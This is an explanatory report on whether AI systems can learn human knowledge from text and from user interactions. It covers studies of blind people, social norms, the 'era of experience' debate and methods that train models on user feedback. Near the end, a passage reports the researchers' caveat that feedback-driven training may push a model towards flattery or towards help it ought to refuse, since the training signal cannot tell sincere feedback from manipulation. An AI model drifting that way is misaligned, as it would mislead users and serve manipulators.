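People blind from birth can learn about colour only indirectly, so what they know about it is one measure of how much can be learned without direct experience. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but might believe the word described their texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this with 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted cards bearing animals' names by shape, skin texture and colour. The average size and height orders were almost identical in the blind and sighted groups, although they varied more among the blind participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives an example of the finer differences.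 Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted ranked bears above cows.

The researchers calculated how closely blind and sighted people's piles matched in the sorting tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The figure was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but blind people's piles had no such pattern.

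Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, because sighted people used a few words for it and agreed on them, whereas they described shape in many different ways. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, but they did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings, but someone who knows only that an animal is a bear can't infer whether it is white or brown.

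Another, simpler explanation may be that two sighted people looking at an elephant have little reason to tell each other it is grey. The researchers measured how consistently people name colours when asked, not how often they mention them.

A later study found the same split with everyday objects. According to the first author's summary in New Savanna's *Theories of color among blind people* (2021), blind adults often disagreed about the usual colour of things such as strawberries and stop signs. But blind and sighted people made the same predictions about objects they had never come across, based on what kind of thing each was and whether colour mattered to its use. For example, according to the National Eye Institute's summary of the study (2021), blind people understand why two bananas are probably the same colour. The researchers think people learn such explanations more readily than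 arbitrary facts, though exactly how blind people learn them is still unknown.

Language also conveys some quite odd associations. Sighted people tend to feel that red is heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age agree, though less strongly.

So Locke was mostly wrong about colour. Talk conveys the general structure of a subject well but its particulars patchily. It is harder to say what this means for machines. A language model is trained on far more language than any blind person will ever hear, and that text certainly includes the fact that polar bears are white. But blind people also learn about objects partly by handling them, such as by peeling a banana, which a language model cannot do. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind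 people mimed animals less often than sighted people did, but mimed objects that they could pick up just as often.

### How models rate the same words as people

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words, using the same instructions as the thousands of people who had already rated them. Some questions were not about any particular sense, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it. A third group was about movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower through actions of the torso.

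People rate such things differently, so the researchers tested whether a model's ratings differed from one person's more than another person's did. GPT-4's ratings showed no sign of a larger difference on any of the seven general scales. They also matched people's ratings on four of the six sensory scales, but on only two of the five movement scales. GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, matched people on four of the general scales and none of the others.

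GPT-4 was also trained on images, and the models with visual training came closer to people mainly on scales related to vision. This suggests that the images helped, although GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

The shortfall on movement is notable because GPT-3.5 only had to predict the ratings people gave when thinking about words, not sense anything itself. Even after training on a huge amount of text, it did not predict very well what people would report about their own bodies.

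But these models are now very old, and the gap may be easy to narrow. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' performance by training them further on some of the human ratings. That improvement came from a written record rather than a body. The models may already have had much of the knowledge and needed practice expressing it, or the ratings may have supplied what ordinary text had left out.

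### What online conversation adds to books and what it leaves out

Most online writing is closer to conversation than to a textbook. A cookbook writer tells readers to fry the onions until soft. On a forum, someone complains that his onions always burn, another person asks what pan he is using, and a third says the heat is too high and the recipe's five-minute cooking time is wrong. The exchange contains a mistake, a diagnosis and a correction, which an author writing for strangers would normally leave out.

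Arguments are useful in a similar way, because people rarely state everyday norms until somebody breaks one, and then they state them at length. In one popular Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel with a relative or flatmate, and strangers vote on who behaved badly and explain why. These explanations can cover questions that few etiquette books do, such as whether a guest may rearrange the host's dishwasher.

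The gaps come partly from what researchers call reporting bias. People tend not to state what they expect others to know already, such as that they picked up a pan by its handle, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013, found far more mentions of people murdering than of people exhaling in a large collection of text. People also write about black sheep far more often than their numbers would suggest.

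A good learner can work out some of what people omit. If someone writes that he burned his hand because he forgot the pan had been in the oven, the learner can infer that the handle gets hot in the oven and stays hot after the pan comes out. Children's books and safety leaflets also state obvious things. Reporting bias is a bigger problem for things that never go wrong in a way worth writing about, or that people couldn't describe if they tried, such as how hard to press on a knife.

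Some experience never becomes public talk. Collins notes that front-line soldiers are often unwilling to describe the worst of combat to anyone who was not there, so outsiders have little chance to learn what war is like by listening to them. Criminal gangs and the very rich keep outsiders away for other reasons. Written exchanges also lose tone of voice, facial expressions and timing, so a reader might not know whether "fine, do it your way" ended an argument or started one.

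### How well models predict social norms

Language models can predict what people consider appropriate in everyday situations without having physically experienced them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling et al., 2025) tested this with 555 scenarios, each pairing an everyday behaviour with a situation. People rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and the researchers compared each model's and each person's ratings with the average. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the people did. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7 percent of people and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8 percent.

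This is strong evidence that it is possible to know a community's norms without living in it. Norms are the core of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and the models had learned them mostly from text. The comparison somewhat favours the models, though, because an average smooths out individual quirks, and training on millions of people's writing already does much of that smoothing. People may also know a norm they don't share, as when someone who thinks it is fine to sing on a bus knows that most people disagree.

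The scenarios also state what is going on, whereas a guest has to notice for himself that the cook has gone quiet. The models' errors were systematic, and different models tended to make the same ones, so asking a second model would not reliably catch the first one's mistakes. The overlap also suggests that the errors come from something the models share, possibly gaps in the written record.

### What the support chats passed on

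The norms study tested only judgements, but *Generative AI at Work* measured performance in a real job. It found that customer-support software trained on recorded conversations improved workers' performance, mostly among the weaker workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared what the workers wrote before and after the tool arrived. Less skilled workers began to write more like the most skilled ones, which is more direct evidence of borrowed habits than the productivity gains are. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They may have accepted suggestions slightly worse than what they would have written themselves.

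The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the software had too few past chats about the rarest ones to learn from. A worker might meet a moderately rare problem once or twice a year, but the company's records contained hundreds of colleagues' attempts at it. In this respect, records can offer more to learn from than a whole working life, because no one person takes part in that many conversations.

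Support chat is a particularly favourable case because the job is almost entirely typing. Everything the worker saw of the customer was also available to the software, so the record left out very little of the interaction. A nurse's notes cover much less of what happens at a bedside.

### Whether reading alone could be enough

Some people go further and doubt that conversation is necessary. They say they learned most of what they know from reading, and they expect a sufficiently good learning algorithm to do the same. Models already train on textbooks, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and many personal stories. An algorithm that could build an accurate picture of the world from these texts would know a great deal about people, including how to influence them.

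The usual reply is that nobody learned about everyday things like doors, chairs, lamps or honey by reading about them. Even people who learn a lot from books often find they learn more when they try to apply what they have read, because the words leave out details.

The two sides are counting different kinds of knowledge. A chemist learned much of what her neighbour doesn't know by reading, but both of them learned most of what they share from experience, and they hardly notice that they know it. The reply is true of people, but it doesn't prove that a machine must learn about doors in the same way. The results on blind people and social norms suggest that a machine could learn much of this shared knowledge second-hand, with the largest gaps in knowledge that involves the body.

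A harder question is whether such a machine could do the work as well as discuss it. The essay *faking versus making* asks whether a system that takes in a vast literature gains only interactional expertise, or could also cope with situations the literature doesn't cover. It guesses that mathematics is a special case, because a reader can reason from known results to important theorems that nobody has stated. That guess looks right, as AI systems have now proved major results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians do much of their work in writing, so a system that has learned to produce the writing has learned a large part of the practice. Gravitational-wave physicists also have to build a detector, and Collins could not have helped them build it even after decades of conversation with them.

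## The case that machines need experience of their own

People have thought about educating machines, rather than programming them, for almost as long as there have been computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. To speed this up, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and teaching it, since an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

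Turing expected the first child machine to be a poor one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another design. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and other children would make fun of it at school, but Turing did not think it needed a normal childhood. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as evidence that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

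He also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. The pupil learns from each one only whether he did well or badly, so the amount of information he receives this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he learned it. The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as a language for giving orders.

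Turing suggested two places to start. One was an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Language models later learned English a third way, from text alone.

### What Silver and Sutton mean by experience

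The best-known recent argument for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but doubt that it can go much further. In their view, developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. The data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

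They add a historical argument. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitates them can't do.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

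Silver and Sutton want systems to learn this way outside mathematics, which would require several changes, including giving each system a continuous stream of experience. A typical chatbot conversation is short and little carries over to the next, whereas a person can spend years learning a language and adjust along the way. A health assistant with its own stream could follow a user's sleep and diet for months and check whether its earlier advice helped.

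The system's actions should also be grounded, meaning that it does things in the world and observes what happens, as well as exchanging text with a user. It might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Rewards should be grounded too. Suppose a system proposes a cake recipe. An expert can read the recipe and grade it, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton call the expert's grade "prejudgement", and argue that a system trained on such grades can never discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Training on reports from people who ate the cake avoids this limit. Exam results, heart rates and profits could serve as grounded rewards in other tasks.

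Sutton went further in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that an ordinary conversation gives it no information about what the right thing to say was. Patel objected that you can ask a model to predict how a user will respond. Sutton answered that the model will not change if the user then responds differently. That is roughly true of a deployed model's weights, though less true of a system that keeps notes. His criticism also applies to how developers use these models, which they could change.

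### Where people come in

People have two roles in Silver and Sutton's scheme, the first of which is to provide goals and feedback. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn signals such as heart rate and daily steps into a reward. If the user was unhappy with the results, their feedback would change which signals counted. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

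People's second role is to be part of the environment. According to a footnote, a dog learns entirely from experience, "but human interaction is part of its experience". A machine living among people could learn about them in the same way. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls learning from conversations with users a core pillar of the era of experience.

This brings Silver and Sutton closer to Collins than one might expect, since all three would put the learner among people. But Collins thinks a learner must become a member of a community, while Silver and Sutton require only that it can observe the consequences of its actions. The dog meets the second condition but not the first. After ten years with a family, it knows a lot about their moods and routines, but it has not learned to talk or to be embarrassed on their behalf.

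To learn from people's feedback, a system also needs some of the skill that the feedback is meant to teach. Silver and Sutton expect a system to notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour, but polite people seldom say they are annoyed.

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, summarize the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." This might work for physics, which is the same for every learner. But manners, like words, are conventions, and a system could not work out how to behave at a funeral or the English word for "spoon" from first principles. To learn either, it would need people in its environment or a record of what they do.

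### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a different argument for experience, based on how much data reaches a child's eyes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his calculation of the optic nerve figure, which assumes two eyes with a million nerve fibres each and 10 bytes a second per fibre. The total is 1,150 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds to 1,000 trillion. The largest language models of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much text, but it is only about one-fiftieth of the data the child has received.

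The least certain number here is the 10 bytes per fibre. LeCun's 20 million bytes a second is 160 million bits, while other estimates for the optic nerves are around 1 to 10 million bits a second. Those would give the child between 7 and 70 trillion bytes, or from about a third of the text to nearly four times as much. LeCun's own figures have also changed. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he now puts both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at roughly 100 trillion bytes. Since 2024, his estimate for the text has grown fivefold and his estimate for the child has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

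Even an accurate byte count would not measure what the child learned. By LeCun's first formula, a baby who stares at a white ceiling for an hour receives 72 billion bytes, while the sentence "the hob is hot" takes 14 and may prevent a burn. Fridman raised this objection in the interview, suggesting that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive and think. He said that people use a mental model that has little to do with words when they imagine a water bottle turned on its side or plan how to pick something up.

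LeCun also argues that repetition in video is useful, which is reasonable because a system can learn to predict one moment from the last only if the two are related. But then much of the extra data helps the learner find the same patterns more reliably, rather than providing 50 times as many patterns. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a system cannot predict much of the detail in a video and should learn to discard it. So by his own account, much of the child's total is of no use.

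People born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up to be competent adults and can even infer much of what animals look like. This makes it hard to believe that the number of bytes reaching the eyes explains much about human knowledge. It doesn't show that experience is unnecessary, because people born blind still have plenty of experience through touch, hearing and movement.

The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* (2025) describes a video model trained on footage from a child's point of view. It performed about as well as leading models trained on 10,000 times as much data. Those models were still worse than people at intuitive physics, though, so the result is stronger evidence that more data alone is not enough than that a child's viewpoint helps.

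Counting words instead reverses the comparison. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, trained on a trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. Children clearly make much better use of the language they get. Perhaps what they see and touch helps them understand it, as LeCun would expect, or perhaps it helps that adults respond to what they say. They may also be born with a better learning algorithm. We can't tell which of these explanations is right by counting bytes or words.

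LeCun and Sutton agree that text is a poor starting point, but they point to different parts of a child's experience. LeCun's comparison counts only what a child sees, all of which a child could take in without moving. Sutton describes an infant who learns by waving his arms and finding out what happens.

### What people inherit from one another

The main objection to Sutton is that people learn very little of what they know by trial and error. Turing, as quoted on Quotewise, said that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power" and must spend about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques before he may make a few discoveries of his own.

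Patel put a version of this to Sutton, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to know how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. No one could work all of this out alone. Hunters improved the method over many generations, and a young hunter has to begin by copying his elders. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, because each generation keeps most of what the last one worked out and adds to it.

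Language models look well placed to benefit from this inheritance. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws indirectly on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. But Farrell and colleagues do not think inheritance is enough, because there would be nothing new to pass on unless somebody perceived the world, acted on it and revised their beliefs. They argue that people do this and large models do not, though they see no reason in principle why a machine never could. That distinction is harder to make now that models design experiments and learn from the results.

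Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be right about intelligence in general. But human-like knowledge includes how to handle situations squirrels never face, such as refusing someone a pay rise, so this report is mostly about the part of learning that Sutton considers small.

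His better reply is that copying itself takes trial and error. A baby can hear the sound his mother makes but has no example of the muscle movements that produce it, so he has to babble until he gets the sound right. The young hunter likewise sees the harpoon go in but cannot feel how hard his uncle pushed. A robot that learns from video has the same problem, but a language model learning to write does not, because its examples and its output are both made of words.

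Inheriting is also often a two-way process, as when the uncle slows down at the step his nephew keeps getting wrong. Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, points out that culture passes between minds only through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, so in principle a camera could record everything the uncle showed his nephew. But the recording would contain corrections to the nephew's mistakes, and a machine that watched it might make different ones.

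### New knowledge and ordinary knowledge

Arguments for experience often mix the claim that a system needs experience to discover things nobody knows with the claim that it needs experience to learn what ordinary people already know. Silver and Sutton argue mainly for the first. In a 2026 announcement from NVIDIA, Silver says researchers have "largely solved the easier problem" of building systems that know what humans know. LeCun makes the second claim when he says that most of our knowledge comes from interaction with the physical world. Sutton seems to believe both, and Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports his view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

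AlphaProof is good evidence for the first claim, at least in mathematics. But AlphaProof began with human proofs, so it does not show that a machine should start from nothing. Patel made this point in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast after the interview, arguing that imitation can help a model learn from real results. Sutton worries that researchers who start with human knowledge tend not to move beyond it.

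The second claim, that machines need experience of their own, has much weaker support. Models that learned mainly from text can predict everyday social norms better than nearly anyone, which would be surprising if that knowledge required first-hand experience. The claim is more plausible for knowledge of the body, where text-trained models did worse.

Some knowledge falls between the two claims because the general pattern has been written down but the particular case has not. A machine can learn from text that many cooks dislike having guests in the kitchen, but it has to be there to find out whether a particular cook minds a particular guest on a given night.

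Trial and error is also much slower in social life than in mathematics, and the results are harder to interpret. AlphaProof could fail millions of times without upsetting anyone, and its checker identified exactly which proofs were valid. A person who went to one dinner every evening would need about 274,000 years to attend 100 million. A system in a million homes could attend that many in 100 days, but it would still have to work out what went wrong at each one. If the hosts did not invite it back, the cause might be a joke it made, its offer to wash up, or something unrelated, such as the hosts moving house.

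## Whether AI systems learn from the people who use them

People often tell a chatbot what it did wrong, since they have no need to be polite about a useless answer and usually want a better one straight away. Several groups of researchers have therefore trained AI systems on what users write and do after an answer. Most of these systems learned how people like answers to be written, and some became better at a task. Fewer learned facts about the world, and the clearest example of a system learning such facts from people is slightly older than ChatGPT.

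### An agent that asked strangers about their photographs

The Stanford software used Instagram comments to ask people about the deer in their pictures. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* that it chose its questions using two scores. One was higher when the software's image-recognition model had low confidence in its answer, which favoured questions about things it could not yet recognise. The other estimated how likely people were to give an informative reply, based on which earlier questions had received one.

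The researchers also ran versions with only one of the scores. The version that used only the score for new information posted 274,893 questions and got about 30,000 replies, because many of its questions were long or hard, such as whether some tools suited left-handed or right-handed people. The version that used only the score for replies got the highest response rate by asking questions such as what time of day it was or what colour a shirt was, but the answers did not improve its recognition. With both scores, the software got 70,000 replies to its 236,000 questions. Its response rate rose from 22 to 33 percent, close to the 37 percent it got when people reworded its questions.

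Krishna and colleagues tested the software on 50,104 questions about other social media pictures, with answers from paid workers. Its accuracy rose from 18.13 to 39.44 percent, while the version designed only to gather information levelled off at 31.4 percent. Training on the same number of examples from existing image collections raised accuracy only from 11.24 to 17.45 percent. Part of that difference must come from the test, because its pictures were more like those on Instagram than those in the collections.

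Today's vision-language models, which take in both images and text, could answer most of these questions without asking anyone. But some replies contained information that no model could have worked out from the picture. One person, asked whether a plane was commercial, added that it was flying from Amsterdam to Saint Martin.

The software learned much less about manners. It came to ask more about colours and materials, and less about things that take more effort to answer, such as why a man was wearing gloves or how many cars were in a scene. However, its only evidence was whether it received a useful answer. Silence could mean that a question was rude or boring, or that nobody had seen it. Paid workers also checked every question before it went out and blocked any that might offend, so the software could not learn from offending people.

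### What users write when an answer disappoints them

Later researchers have mostly relied on implicit feedback, which is what users' reactions reveal about an answer without anyone asking them to rate it. Chatbot companies keep most of their users' conversations private. The main public collection is WildChat, whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), it contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that WildChat's participants are not typical of ChatGPT's users, and that heavy users are especially common among them.

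Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages in WildChat. They found that 27.07 percent opened a conversation and 40.40 percent made a new request. Another 26.51 percent retried the previous request with feedback, 4.77 percent retried it without feedback, and only 1.25 percent expressed satisfaction. After a user's fifth message, the share of retries with feedback rises to 83.15 percent, presumably because most people who got what they wanted had already left.

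Other counts are lower than Jin and colleagues' figure, which works out at 36 percent of follow-up messages. Jin and colleagues also counted people who added a detail or clarified the request, and some of those may have thought of something new. *WildReward* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of follow-up messages contain negative feedback and about 82 percent contain no explicit feedback. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which removed many recurring prompt templates from WildChat, found at least one criticism of the chatbot in 20,148 of the remaining 135,901 conversations, or about 15 percent.

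Complaints are fairly common and praise is very rare. That makes the other messages hard to interpret, because people may move on to a new topic whether they are happy with an answer or have given up on it.

### Training on rewritten answers

Jin and colleagues developed two ways of learning from WildChat. In the first, a model receives its disappointing answer together with the user's complaint, and writes a new answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the new answer to the original request, and less likely to give the old one. If this works, the next person who asks something similar gets the better answer without complaining.

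The second method also covers requests that users didn't follow up on. A language model reads a user's earlier chats and writes a short description of what that person likes, such as answers with plenty of statistics. The model in training then drafts 64 answers to a request. Another model scores them using the description, and training favours the best answer over the worst.

The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's text, they kept the users' messages and had Llama write substitutes for ChatGPT's replies. The users' complaints were real, but they were about ChatGPT's original replies rather than Llama's substitutes.

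The researchers had a stronger model compare each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users with long histories. That model chose untrained Llama's answers 32.5 percent of the time. This rose to 52.0 percent after training on rewrites and to 51.3 percent after training with user descriptions. Ten people also compared the trained models with untrained Llama and preferred the trained ones about 73 percent of the time.

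Much of this improvement had little to do with users' feedback, though. When Llama rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints, training on those rewrites still produced about 70 percent of the gain, bringing it to 46.3 percent. Scoring the drafts for general quality, with no description of the user, brought it to 47.9 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test in which a model judges answers to requests that aren't tied to a particular user, user descriptions raised Llama's score from 20.9 to 77.9, and general quality scores raised it to 77.0.

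Learning from users mostly helped the model tailor its answers to individuals. The judge also assessed how well answers suited the person. Llama trained on rewrites scored 54.6 percent, and 62.5 percent when it could also use a description of the person. Untrained Llama gained less than two points from the description, so the trained model had learned to use it.

WildChat has few examples of people correcting a chatbot's reasoning on hard problems, so Jin and colleagues simulated them. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems in which people had already marked the wrong steps. A simulated user then said something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy from 26.5 to 31.8 percent on four reasoning tests, two of which went beyond maths.

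This is an improvement in task skill, and the tests have right answers, so the measurement does not depend on a judge's taste. But the simulated user gave unusually reliable feedback, because he complained only about solutions that someone had already checked and found wrong. A real student who asks a chatbot for help often can't tell which step is wrong.

### Training on each word of an answer

Rewriting an answer takes time and may change things the user never complained about. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to learn from a complaint without writing a new answer. A model can often correct itself once a user has told it what was wrong, so the method, called self-distillation, trains the model to respond as it would have if it had seen the user's reaction in advance.

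It works like this:

1. Take a conversation up to some request (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Go through the answer one token at a time, and find the probability the model gave each token when it had seen only the conversation and the answer so far.
3. Put the user's next message into the prompt, with a note that it comes from the future, and find the probability of each token again.
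4. Raise the probability of tokens that became more likely and lower the probability of those that became less likely.

The signal for the token in position i is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the probabilities the model assigns, and y with the subscript "<i" is the part of the answer before token i. The signal is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the message makes no difference.

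In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that he said YES or NO only. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Token in the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
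| the comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

YES was the right way to begin, so its probability hardly changes. The error was continuing after it, so the comma gets by far the strongest penalty. Because the probabilities of all next tokens must add up to one, lowering the comma's probability raises the probability of the alternatives, including stopping after YES. A simple thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including YES.

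The signal also tends to disappear when the user's next message is unrelated to the model's response. If a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the signals for the email are close to zero. If the user asks for a more formal version instead, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large penalties. However, the method can only teach a model what it can understand once a user points it out. A model that doesn't understand the complaint will give much the same probabilities as before, or change the wrong ones.

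Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 user reactions. They took these from a subset that other researchers had selected because users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The table gives scores before and after training:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
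| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are modest, and the largest is on the test scored by how much a judge likes the answers. The models' knowledge barely changed. They seem to have learned mainly what people want from an answer, and also how to follow instructions a little more carefully.

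The researchers also checked that the models were not just copying ChatGPT. When they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers and ignored the users' reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, from 49.3 to 50.7, when trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations, but it got slightly worse at maths and coding.

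The same method can adapt a model to one person, although the researchers tested this only with simulated users. One preferred short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95 percent. When the simulated user's preferences suddenly reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

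A message may justify changing some future answers but not others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a correction is lost once the feedback is no longer in the model's context. However, the paper also notes that a single reply may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or may not be a reliable basis for any lasting change. In the water example, the request itself contains the condition, so the model can learn to give one-word answers to people who ask for them. A user who only complains that an answer is too long might want shorter answers in general, or might just be reading on his phone.

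Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions, that their method trains a model towards whatever the user values. Users sometimes value flattery, or help that a model should refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the training signal alone cannot distinguish sincere feedback from manipulation.

### Verdicts and corrections

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from users' verdicts and advice while they use it. The paper calls verdicts evaluative signals and advice directive signals. A user who writes "thanks, looks good" gives only a verdict, while the comment "you should have checked the file first" contains both.

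After each reply from the user, a second model rates the AI's last action several times as good, bad or neutral, and the majority rating becomes a score. The second model also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, writes it as a short hint. The system then uses the hint to find which tokens become more or less likely, roughly as Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's whole message. The researchers combine the score and the hint because almost every reply yields a score but only some yield a hint.

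A bad hint can push a model towards words it would almost never use, which makes training unstable. The system therefore compares several hints and picks the one that changes the model's most likely next words the least. It also limits how much any one token counts in training.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, with three simulated users working on school maths problems. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, with no bold type or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, which meant at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated a preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to suit the user three times in a row.

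When all three users shared one model, combining scores and hints helped: it took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two memory systems that only kept notes took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions, almost as few as scores alone. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights took 15.0 sessions and keeping notes took 15.1.

For a single user, a notebook worked just as well, at least for preferences that fit in a sentence. The simulated users followed simple rules, so they can't show whether this also holds for preferences that are harder to state. Unlike real people, they also don't get bored, change the subject or complain about the wrong thing.

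### Learning from what people keep and buy

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its models partly on what users do. It began with Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor used people's decisions to accept or reject its suggestions as training data. According to Cursor, a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The model must have learned partly when not to make a suggestion, and a similar skill would also be useful for a robot helping in someone's kitchen.

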